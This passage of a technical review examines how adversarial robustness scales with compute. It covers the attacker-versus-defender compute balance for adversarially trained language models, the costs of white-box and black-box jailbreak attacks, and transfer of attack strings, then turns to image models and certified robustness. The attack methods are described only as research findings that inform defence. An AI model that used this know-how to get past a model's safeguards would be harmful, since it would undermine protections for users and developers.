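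The slope also doesn't reflect that a defender trains a model once, while an attacker needs compute for every input. Suppose that training takes 10¹⁸ operations and an attack takes 10¹⁵ per input. With a slope of 0.8, doubling the training compute adds 10¹⁸ operations for the defender and 0.74 × 10¹⁵ for each attacked input. After about 1,350 attacked inputs, attackers have used more extra compute than the defender. At a 2% success rate, an attacker has to try about 50 inputs for each success. For a widely used model, the total increase in compute can therefore be larger for attackers than for the defender, even if the slope is below 1.

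Developers lose some of this advantage because they have to spend compute again on each new model and because attackers can reuse the attacks they find. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised attack strings on a model with half a billion parameters and tried them on one with eight billion. The strings worked on 15% of harmful requests. Optimising them for longer on the small model did not raise that figure much, so reuse saved compute but limited the attack's success.

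The lines are uncertain. Howe and colleagues interpolated to find the compute at which attacks on each model reached a 2% success rate. They tested each model on 500 attacked examples, so this rate corresponds to about ten successes, with a standard error of about three.

### Whether larger models shift the balance

Howe and colleagues qualify their own result by noting that, for the same amount of defence compute, a larger model takes more compute to attack. They argue that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. This is a demanding standard for defence, because it compares the compute needed to attack one input with the compute needed for all of adversarial training.

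Some of the shift would occur even if larger models learned no better. Suppose a model ten times as large needs the same number of training rounds and attack steps. Each step takes ten times as much compute, so A and D both rise tenfold. In A = k × D^0.8, this multiplies k by 10^0.2, or 1.58. At equal defence compute, attacking the larger model then takes 58% more compute simply because the model takes more compute to run.

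Measuring both sides' compute as a share of pretraining compute removes this effect, and the reanalysis suggests that some benefit remains. The adversarial training needed to cut the white-box attack's success rate to 10% falls from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for one with 2.6 billion parameters. When a model is ten times larger, an attack with a fixed number of steps takes ten times as much compute, while the training to withstand it takes only four times as much.

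That calculation leaves out the compute needed to pretrain the larger model. Pretraining compute for Pythia grows in proportion to model size, so a developer who builds a model ten times as large only to make it more robust needs ten times as much compute for pretraining, and the attacker needs ten times as much for each attack step. The two grow in proportion, which is equivalent to a slope of 1. If the developer also trains the larger model on more data, as is usual, the slope falls below 1. The shift helps most when the developer wanted a larger model anyway.

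It is also unclear whether the trend will continue. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* finds weak evidence that the compute needed for defence rises faster at larger model sizes (p = 0.06). For the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the compute exponent could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87. The attack compute figures for the largest Pythia model are also less reliable, because a software bug sometimes undercounted them, and Howe and colleagues corrected one of their charts by hand. Their offence–defence lines come from two-label classifiers with at most 11.6 billion parameters, so extending them to much larger models that write open-ended answers means guessing about the effects of both size and task.

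### Cheaper defences

Howe and colleagues tested only one defence and noted that one that needs less compute might change the slopes. The main candidate is latent adversarial training, which alters a model's internal activations during training instead of searching for harmful text. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a version of Howe and colleagues' text-based method. The table gives the white-box attack's success rate on film reviews.

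| Model | No defence | Text-based training | Latent training | Compute saved per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 58% | 2% | 22 times less |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99% | 35% | 10% | 5 times less |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 19% | 14% | 6 times less |

On these three models, latent training used less compute and was more effective. But it did worse than text-based training on other tasks, which He and colleagues tested on Pythia-1.4B. On the spam task, the attack succeeded 29% of the time after latent training and 11% after text-based training. On password matching, it succeeded 88% and 4% of the time, respectively. He and colleagues suggest that latent training works poorly when the added string is about as long as the original text.

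These results do not establish a new slope. He et al. evaluated the models with ten attack steps on 100 examples, while Howe et al. used up to 128 steps on 500. He et al. also compared compute per training step, not the total needed to withstand a growing attack. The text-based method had only four to seven rounds and might have improved with more. Still, a 5- to 22-fold reduction in compute is large compared with the effect of a slope slightly below 1. At a slope of 0.8, defence compute must grow 3,000-fold before attack compute falls behind by a factor of five.

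Defenders may also be able to train on shorter attacks than they face. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that add a string of M tokens to a harmful request. For a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems, they proved an upper bound on robust error that depends on the ratio of √M to the length of the training strings. If the attacker makes the string four times as long, the defender only has to double the training length to keep this ratio constant.

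In experiments on five language models, attack success rose with the same ratio. Training on strings of 20 tokens reduced the success rate of attacks using up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. This favours the defender, but only against longer versions of the same attack. An attacker can also spend more compute searching for a string of the same length.

### Cheaper attacks

Attackers can switch methods too, so breaking a model takes only as much compute as the most efficient method that works. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the average compute, in trillions of operations, needed to reach a 50% success rate on 200 harmful requests, using three sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model.

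| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Black-box, with a second language model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Black-box, without one | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

The white-box attack needed 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, but the largest model was about 15 times the size, so most of the increase came from each step using more compute. The black-box attack that used the least compute needed only 2.8 times as much on the largest model as on the smallest and still succeeded on 94% of requests within ten attempts. An attacker who can choose either attack would use 22.8 trillion operations instead of 400 trillion. These totals include the compute of a separate model that judges each answer. The judge is the same size for every target, so including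 it makes the compute for attacks that use little of it look less sensitive to the target's size than it is.

When a language model writes the attacks, the attacker can draw on that model's capability as well as on compute. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

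Extra safety training can also make a model more resistant to some attacks but less resistant to others. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to a version with additional reinforcement learning for safety. The additional training increased the compute needed for the two black-box attacks by 43% and 16%. The white-box attack never reached 50% success against the original model within its ten steps, but it did so against the safety-trained version using 189 trillion operations. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to training on adversarial prompts in ordinary language, which look very different from the strings that a white-box attack finds.

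## Whether the CIFAR-10 trends hold for larger images and web-scale training

The scaling laws for robust accuracy come from one family of networks, Wide ResNets, and from images 32 pixels wide. ImageNet allows a test on larger images, which researchers usually train on at 224 × 224 pixels, and the web can supply a billion more real images.

Robust accuracies on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are not directly comparable, so it is more useful to compare how fast they grow with scale. An attacker can change 150,528 colour values in an ImageNet picture, rather than 3,072, but the usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget. The budget makes a large difference. The best network in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) had 56.3% robust accuracy at 4/255. A network of the same design, trained further for attacks of 8/255, reached only 33.2% at that budget.

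### Modern networks on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille showed in 2019 that deeper ResNets are more robust on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues later studied newer designs, mainly vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network. They first improved the training recipe for a small ConvNeXt with 28.6 million parameters. Each row of the table adds one change to the previous one, and robust accuracy means accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

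| Training recipe | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 passes from random weights | 64.2% | 37.6% |
| Start from an ordinarily trained network | 69.1% | 42.2% |
| Distort and blend the training images heavily | 69.1% | 47.5% |
| 300 passes instead of 50 | 72.7% | 49.5% |

The recipe added 12 points without adding parameters, and the resulting network outperformed an earlier one 3.6 times its size. Starting from a network already trained on the larger ImageNet-21K dataset in the ordinary way brought no further benefit.

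They then trained larger versions for 50 passes each:

| Parameters | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.6 million | 69.1% | 47.5% | 21.6 |
| 50.3 million | 74.1% | 52.4% | 21.7 |
| 88.8 million | 75.3% | 54.4% | 20.9 |

The largest network takes 3.5 times as much compute per image as the smallest and is 6.9 points more robust, a gain of nearly 13 points per tenfold increase in compute. Longer training helped much less. Five times as many passes over the data added 1.8 points to the largest network, and six times as many added 2.0 to the smallest. Both gains equal about 2.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is close to the CIFAR-10 rate.

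### Adversarial training on a billion images

The largest test of scale so far is AdvXL, a training method from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained vision transformers of up to a billion parameters on up to a billion images. To make this affordable, they split training into two stages:

1. Train for a long time on shrunken images (112 × 112 pixels or smaller) with an attack of only one or two steps.
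2. Train briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack.

On ImageNet alone, shrinking the images to 112 × 112 cut compute by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only 2.0 points. Using one attack step instead of three in the first stage halved the remaining compute without lowering robust accuracy. The second stage was essential, since it raised robust accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5%. Without these savings, the largest run would have taken about 20 times as much compute.

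Pictures from the web come with captions instead of class labels, so Wang, Li and colleagues used the text half of a model in the style of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It turns each caption into a list of numbers and stays fixed during training. The image network learns to turn each attacked picture into a list of numbers that matches the list for its own caption better than those for the other captions in the batch.

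The next table shows what each kind of scaling added. Compute is relative to the first row. Robust accuracy is measured against 20-step PGD at 4/255. ViT-B has about 87 million parameters, ViT-L about 300 million and ViT-H about 630 million. "Images seen" counts repeats in the first stage.

| Network | Training data | Images seen | Compute | Natural | Robust | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet (1.28 million) | 256 million | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% | 20.5 |
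| ViT-L | ImageNet | 256 million | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% | 20.1 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet | 256 million | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% | 21.6 |
| ViT-L | + ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 256 million | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% | 19.7 |
| ViT-L | + ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% | 18.9 |
| ViT-H | + ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% | 18.5 |
| ViT-L | + LAION (400 million) | 2.56 billion | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% | 18.3 |
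| ViT-H | + DataComp (1.3 billion) | 5.12 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% | 15.1 |

In the first three rows, where only the network grows, eleven times the compute raises robust accuracy by 2.4 points. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H adds almost nothing on ImageNet alone but 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K. More varied data helps even when the network, the compute and the number of images seen stay the same, since ViT-L gains 1.4 points from switching to the larger set. When network, data and training length all grow, 77 times the compute raises robust accuracy by 15.7 points, or about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute.

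So robust accuracy grows slowly on ImageNet, as it does on CIFAR-10, when the number of images is fixed, and three to four times as fast when the number of images grows too. This supports the data view, though larger networks are needed to use the extra data. The extra images were also real photographs with new content, whereas CIFAR-10 researchers have mostly added images from generators trained on the same 50,000 pictures.

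The best architecture also changes with scale. A ConvNeXt beat a vision transformer of similar size by 1.7 points on ImageNet alone, but lost by 3.7 points when larger versions of both were trained on LAION. A scaling law fitted to one architecture family could therefore be wrong for another.

For the final comparison, Wang, Li and colleagues added a short training stage on 336 × 336 images and measured robustness with AutoAttack. ViT-H reached 69.8% robust accuracy and ViT-g, a billion-parameter network, reached 71.0%, both with 83.9% natural accuracy. The best earlier network had 59.6% robust and 78.9% natural accuracy, but used about a twelfth of ViT-g's compute. ViT-g was also more robust than any earlier network to attacks not used in its training. With an ℓ2 budget of 2, its robust accuracy was 70.4%, compared with the previous best of 56.2%.

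The published compute figures match a count of forward passes alone, with each multiplication and addition counted as one operation. By Bartoldson and colleagues' counting method, ViT-g took roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about twice as much as their CIFAR-10 record. Much smaller compute budgets therefore don't explain the faster growth on ImageNet.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, have since reached 71.54% under AutoAttack by scaling up generated images and network size. This is roughly level with ViT-g, since RobustBench tests ImageNet models on 5,000 images, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.6 points. The result suggests that generated images can serve the same purpose as web images on ImageNet. However, Pan, Tang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RobustBench* that large synthetic training sets can closely resemble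 the benchmark's test images, which may inflate robustness scores.

### Vision-language models

ImageNet scores may not reveal whether a model has overfit to ImageNet. CLIP-style models make it possible to test for this because they can classify images "zero-shot", by comparing them with the names of classes they were never specifically trained to recognise.

Most attempts to make CLIP robust briefly fine-tune the ordinary model's image encoder on attacked ImageNet pictures. TeCoA trains the encoder to pick the right class name, while FARE keeps the features of an attacked picture close to the original model's features. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead used adversarial training from the start, on about 5.8 billion samples from DataComp. Their model, ΔCLIP, took about a week to train on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The table gives natural and robust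 accuracy at 4/255 on ImageNet and on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of car models.

| Model | ImageNet, natural | ImageNet, robust | Cars, natural | Cars, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 79.4% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 37.8% | 8.5% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 63.8% | 12.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 91.7% | 88.0% |

The fine-tuned models keep some robustness on ImageNet and lose most of it on cars. ΔCLIP is also a larger network with higher-resolution input, but its advantage is too large to come from size alone. Its robustness varies widely between datasets. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it had only 37.8% natural and 5.0% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it had 68.0% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, less than the best specialised networks achieve at twice that budget.

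Fine-tuning remains popular because it takes far less compute. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) attributes fine-tuning's poor transfer to training on a classification dataset, which differs from CLIP's original training, and proposes a method closer to the original. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) improves on FARE by 6.4 points on average, but at a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

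Robust image networks also protect models that answer questions about pictures. LLaVA, an open model of this kind, feeds the output of an image network into a language model. With ordinary CLIP, its accuracy on a standard question set fell from 71.5% to 0.3% under attacks of 4/255. Wang, Xie and colleagues replaced CLIP with ΔCLIP, and accuracy fell only from 74.8% to 59.6%. Adversarially training the whole model with attacks of 8/255 raised its accuracy under such attacks from 41.1% to 52.4% but lowered its accuracy on unattacked images to 69.5%.

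The same training on top of ordinary CLIP failed completely. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) likewise reports that this training made a LLaVA model with ordinary CLIP worse on both unaltered and attacked pictures.

Malik, Naseer and Khan argue that adversarial training on captioned pictures is crucial and that scale alone is not enough. They mapped the features of several robust networks into CLIP's feature space and tested their zero-shot robustness. The AdvXL networks did well and networks trained only on ImageNet did poorly. But the AdvXL networks had seen both captions and about a thousand times as many distinct pictures, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of captions from that of more pictures. In an earlier study, *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025), size mattered less than training.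 On a captioning test at 4/255, LLaVA scored 35 with FARE, 74 with AdvXL's ViT-H and 77 with AdvXL's billion-parameter network, where a higher score means closer agreement with human-written captions.

### A scaling law for a different kind of robustness

A scaling law does exist for large ImageNet models, but it describes ordinary training and another kind of test. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 published models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over six kinds of altered pictures: random changes of colour and brightness, two kinds of geometric pattern laid over the picture, manipulations with added objects, corruptions such as blur and noise, and artistic renditions. Separate fits for parameters N and training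 images D gave:

ASR in % = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(N)

ASR in % = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(D)

A tenfold increase in parameters is associated with a 13.4-point drop in success rate, and a tenfold increase in data with a 3.2-point drop. But larger models usually train on more data, and when both factors are fitted together, the drops are 12.5 points for size and only 0.46 for data.

This seems to contradict AdvXL, where data mattered more, but the tests measure different kinds of robustness. The six tests measure average-case robustness, the error rate over changes drawn without regard to the model, whereas AutoAttack approximates worst-case robustness, where a picture counts as a failure if any allowed change causes an error.

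A model can become much better at tolerating random changes and still be easy to attack, as the linear unit from the panda example illustrates. Moving all 150,000 inputs by 0.007 in the worst direction changed its output by 10.5. If each input moves by 0.007 in a random direction instead, most of the effects cancel. Since every weight has a magnitude of 0.01, the output then typically changes by 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,000, or about 0.03.

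Real models behave this way. One of the 36 is an OpenAI CLIP model with 428 million parameters, for which the size law gives an average success rate of 26%. The ordinary CLIP in the table above is a higher-resolution version of that model, and at 4/255 the attack succeeded on every picture. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) found that ordinary training on about a billion images greatly improved robustness to corruptions, but white-box attacks remained fairly easy. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), convolutional networks pre-trained on very large datasets were no more robust to such attacks than those without that pre-training.

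Even as a law of average-case robustness, the fit should be interpreted cautiously. The 36 models differ in architecture, training method and data quality as well as size. When Zimmerli and colleagues compared CLIP models with the same architecture, the ones trained on more data were almost always more robust. Data quantity looks unimportant across the full set because some of the best models, the DINOv2 family, were trained on only 142 million carefully selected images. The size law also predicts an attack success rate of zero at about 35 billion parameters, so the trend must flatten before then. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

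### Whether the ImageNet results contradict a ceiling

AdvXL's results contradict the idea that robust accuracy always grows by only two or three points per tenfold increase in compute. They don't rule out a ceiling, though, because accuracy can rise quickly while still far below it.

The existing runs do little to determine where robust accuracy levels off. Each curve below assumes a different ceiling, and the distance to that ceiling shrinks by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in compute. All the curves pass through the first and last rows of the AdvXL table, which give 52.5% robust accuracy at a compute of 1 and 68.2% at 77.

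| Assumed ceiling | Distance closed per tenfold increase | 10 times the last run | 1,000 times the last run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36% | 72% | 77% |
| 90% | 25% | 74% | 81% |
| 100% | 19% | 74% | 83% |
| None (straight line) | – | 77% | 93% |

If the ceiling is 90%, the distance to it shrinks by 25% per tenfold increase, almost exactly the rate that the additive law of Bartoldson and colleagues gives for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet runs could therefore lie on the same kind of curve, but further below the ceiling. However, a ceiling of 100% fits them about as well.

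The runs in between all fall below these curves, so there is no sign of growth slowing within this range. But the last run had the most images and one of the largest networks, and was the only one to use images from DataComp. We cannot separate a network-size term, a data term and a floor using eight runs that change several things at once. Bartoldson and colleagues needed more than 200 runs to do so on CIFAR-10, and their two laws with a floor still gave different values for it.

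The 90% ceiling estimated for CIFAR-10 should not be applied to ImageNet. It is partly due to attacked images that people cannot recognise either, and these should be rarer on ImageNet, where the perturbation budget is half as large and the photographs are much more detailed. Finding ImageNet's ceiling, if there is one, would take a similar grid of training runs that varies network size, the number of distinct images and training length separately.

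## Whether provable guarantees improve with scale

The robust accuracies reported for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are upper bounds, whereas certified accuracy is a lower bound that no stronger attack can reduce. Researchers have scaled certificates to large networks in two main ways. Randomised smoothing takes a vote among a network's predictions on many noisy copies of an image and works with any network. Lipschitz networks limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input, which restricts their design but allows a proof from a single run of the network. Both methods usually certify robustness to ℓ2 perturbations.

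### A vote under noise

Older proof methods could not handle networks large enough for ImageNet. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the problem by certifying the vote instead of the network. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, ask the network for a label, and repeat. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label. If a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below R can change that answer:

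R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. In practice p₂ is set to its largest possible value, 1 − p₁, which simplifies the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁). With σ = 0.5, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64 for 90% of the votes and 1.16 for 99%.

An attacker who shifts the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The proof is based on the network that would lose the most votes from this shift, given its votes on the original image. That network has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift, and its winning share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.4 reduces the share from 90% to 68%, and a shift of 0.64 reduces it to 50%, where the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone can never justify a larger radius.

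Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a large network, so they estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower bound. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if the network gives every copy the same label, the largest radius it can certify is 3.20σ with 10,000 copies, 3.81σ with 100,000 and 4.35σ with a million.

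Classifying more noisy copies of an image adds little to the radius that can be certified, so certifying a large radius takes more noise, which hides the image's content. With a noise level of σ = 0.25, a ResNet-50 had 67% natural accuracy on ImageNet and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, it had 44% natural accuracy and 12% certified accuracy at a radius of 3.

### Large pretrained denoisers

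Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so denoised smoothing cleans each noisy copy before classifying it. The early denoisers were weak. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced them with a published diffusion model of 552 million parameters and passed its output to a published classifier of 305 million, without training either model further. They matched σ to the corresponding noise level of the diffusion model and ran a single denoising step, because the usual many-step process tends to add sharp details missing from the original picture.

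The table compares certified accuracies on ImageNet.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best earlier result | Carlini and colleagues | Their natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.0% | 57.0% | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| 1.0 | 37.0% | 44.6% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| 1.5 | 29.0% | 39.8% | 38.1% | 77.1% |
| 2.0 | 19.0% | 30.4% | 29.5% | 60.0% |
| 3.0 | 12.0% | 23.4% | 13.1% | 60.0% |

The large models added 14 points at a radius of 0.5 but nothing at 1.5 or above. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under heavy noise the denoiser generates content from another class.

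Much of the gain at small radii came from the classifier. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, repeated the method with a classifier of about 90 million parameters, which had a natural accuracy of 81.35%, compared with 88.6% for the original. Certified accuracy fell by 10 points to 61.0% at a radius of 0.5, and by 13 points to 41.4% at a radius of 1.0. The difference was even larger for another method, *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). That paper reported 53.0% at a radius of 1.5, but Lei and colleagues got 28.2% with their smaller classifier.

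However, a better classifier is not necessarily larger. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues compared an 87-million-parameter transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K with a 36-million-parameter Wide ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.5, the transformer had a certified accuracy of 63.0% and the Wide ResNet 55.7%. After a little extra training on denoised images, the Wide ResNet reached 63.8%.

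### The time each certificate takes

Lei and colleagues timed the main smoothing methods on one GPU. They also proposed rRCM, a network that denoises and classifies in a single pass. They train it first to produce similar internal features for the same picture at neighbouring noise levels, then to label noisy pictures. DensePure, like the method of Carlini and colleagues, uses a diffusion model, but it uses several denoising steps and repeated votes.

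| Method | Noisy copies | Time per ImageNet image | Certified, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on noisy images | 100,000 | 1 min 20 s | 49.0% | 37.0% |
| Single-step diffusion denoising | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 61.0% | 41.4% |
| DensePure | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s | 64.6% | 38.4% |
| rRCM, 90 million parameters | 10,000 | 6 s | 62.6% | 45.2% |
| rRCM, 90 million parameters | 100,000 | 53 s | 63.0% | 45.6% |
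| rRCM, 177 million parameters | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 64.0% | 51.2% |

Certifying one ImageNet image takes 52 minutes on one GPU, so certifying all 50,000 validation images would take about five years. Researchers therefore certify small samples, here 500 images, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about two percentage points.

Doubling the size of rRCM added 1.0 point at a radius of 0.5 and 5.6 points at 1.0, while using ten times as many noisy copies added 0.4 points at both radii. At these radii, a larger network is the better use of compute. Lei and colleagues saw no plateau, but their largest network is small by current standards. They expect the noise to impose a limit, because a heavily corrupted picture contains too little information to identify its class.

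Answering without a certificate is much faster. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to classify an ImageNet picture in 0.15 seconds, with 65% accuracy. The classifier gave no answer for 12% of pictures because the vote was too close.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times faster than standard smoothing. It replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network around each image. It also reports far higher certified accuracy, such as 81.0% versus 29.2% for the best earlier method on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3 (the sizes of all the changes add up to at most 3). These certificates depend on the approximation being accurate, so they are weaker evidence than certificates that assume nothing about the network.

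### Proofs from a Lipschitz constant

Dividing the winning class's lead by the Lipschitz constant of that lead gives a certified radius. If the network's whole list of scores has Lipschitz constant L, the difference between two scores can change at most √2 × L times as fast as the input, so:

R = (top score − next score) / (√2 × L)

With L = 1, a lead of 0.2 certifies a radius of 0.14, or 36/255, the usual test radius for these networks. A radius of 1 needs a lead of 1.41. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network and involves no sampling error.

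A useful L is hard to find. Computing the exact constant is intractable for a large network, so researchers multiply the constants of its layers. This gives a valid but often very loose upper bound. Suppose one layer doubles its input horizontally and halves it vertically, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product bound is 2 × 2 = 4. Ten such pairs still have a true constant of 1, while the bound grows to about a million.

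Orthogonal matrices avoid this looseness. They only rotate or reflect their input, which preserves its length, so each layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 and the product of these constants is 1 at any depth.

### Why larger Lipschitz networks used to gain little

Until recently, most Lipschitz networks had at most tens of millions of parameters, and the larger ones were often no better. On Tiny-ImageNet, at a perturbation radius of 36/255, the SLL design reached 23.2% certified accuracy with 1.1 billion parameters, while the Sandwich design reached 24.7% with 39 million.

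Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, traced part of the problem to residual blocks, which make very deep ordinary networks trainable. A residual block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K, so with K = 1 the network's bound doubles at every block. A block reaches its bound only if the correction points in the same direction as the input, which is unlikely in high dimensions. Transformers have a further problem because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

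LiResNet makes the correction in each block linear, so the whole block is a single linear map whose Lipschitz constant is easy to compute. The nonlinear steps come between blocks. Its training loss also pushes back every rival class at once instead of only the closest one, which matters when there are many classes. LiResNet's certified accuracy improved with depth, unlike that of earlier designs, and it produced the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet, for 35.0% of images at a radius of 36/255.

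Keeping layers orthogonal during training also took a lot of computation. The usual approach is to store an unconstrained matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one at every step, often with matrix inversions or Fourier transforms.

### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, removed most of that expense and trained Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters. Their method keeps each weight matrix orthogonal throughout training:

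1. Turn the gradient into an antisymmetric matrix A, which describes a small rotation.
2. Multiply the weights by exp(A), which is orthogonal. Because A is small, I + A + A²/2 is usually close enough, with one or two more terms when A is larger.
3. After each pass through the data, replace the weights with the nearest exactly orthogonal matrix to remove accumulated errors.

LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with shifts. Each block moves a sixteenth of its channels one position in each of four directions, so neighbouring parts of the picture can interact. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson proved that, on a single channel with wrap-around edges, a convolution preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The nonlinear step takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. These operations work in low-precision arithmetic, so a pass through ImageNet with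 the billion-parameter network took 8.9 minutes on eight GPUs, less than the 10.5 minutes for BRONet, an earlier Lipschitz network with 86 million parameters.

The next table gives the ImageNet results, with a separate network trained for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Natural (trained for 36/255) | Certified at 36/255 | Natural (trained for 1) | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
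| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Going from one to two billion parameters added 0.9 points at a radius of 36/255 and 1.3 at a radius of 1. But BRONet with synthetic images came within half a point of the largest LipNeXt at less than a twentieth of its size, so extra data can replace much of the model size here too.

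Smoothing still does much better at a radius of 1. The 177-million-parameter rRCM, trained on the same dataset, reached a certified accuracy of 51.2%, more than twice that of the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt. Smoothing doesn't require a Lipschitz limit on the underlying network, but each certificate takes thousands of runs of the network and has a small chance of being wrong.

### Width and depth

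To separate the effects of width and depth, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained smaller sets of networks on 400 ImageNet classes and certified them at a radius of 1. Each row compares two networks of about the same size. The networks in the "wider" columns all have 32 layers, and those in the "deeper" columns are all 2,048 channels wide.

| Parameters | Wider: channels | Natural | Certified | Deeper: layers | Natural | Certified |
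|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% | 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 128 million | 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% | 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 256 million | 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% | 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 1 billion | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Widening the network added 1.6 to 2.0 points with every doubling of parameters, or about 6 points per tenfold increase, with no sign of slowing. Adding layers helped less each time, and going from 64 to 128 layers added nothing.

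That stall may not be real, because in another comparison of billion-parameter networks, the same combination of 128 layers and 2,048 channels has a certified accuracy of 28.9% instead of 26.8%. With the higher figure, the last doubling of depth would have added two points. Differences of a point or two between single runs are therefore weak evidence, although the steady trend with width is harder to attribute to chance. In the billion-parameter comparison, 32 layers did best at 30.0%, and the other shapes, from 8 to 128 layers, were all within 1.4 points of that.

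### Larger networks on a small dataset

On CIFAR-10, a fourfold increase in network size without synthetic training images improved natural accuracy and certified accuracy at the smallest radius, but lowered certified accuracy at the larger radii.

| Parameters | Synthetic images | Natural | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
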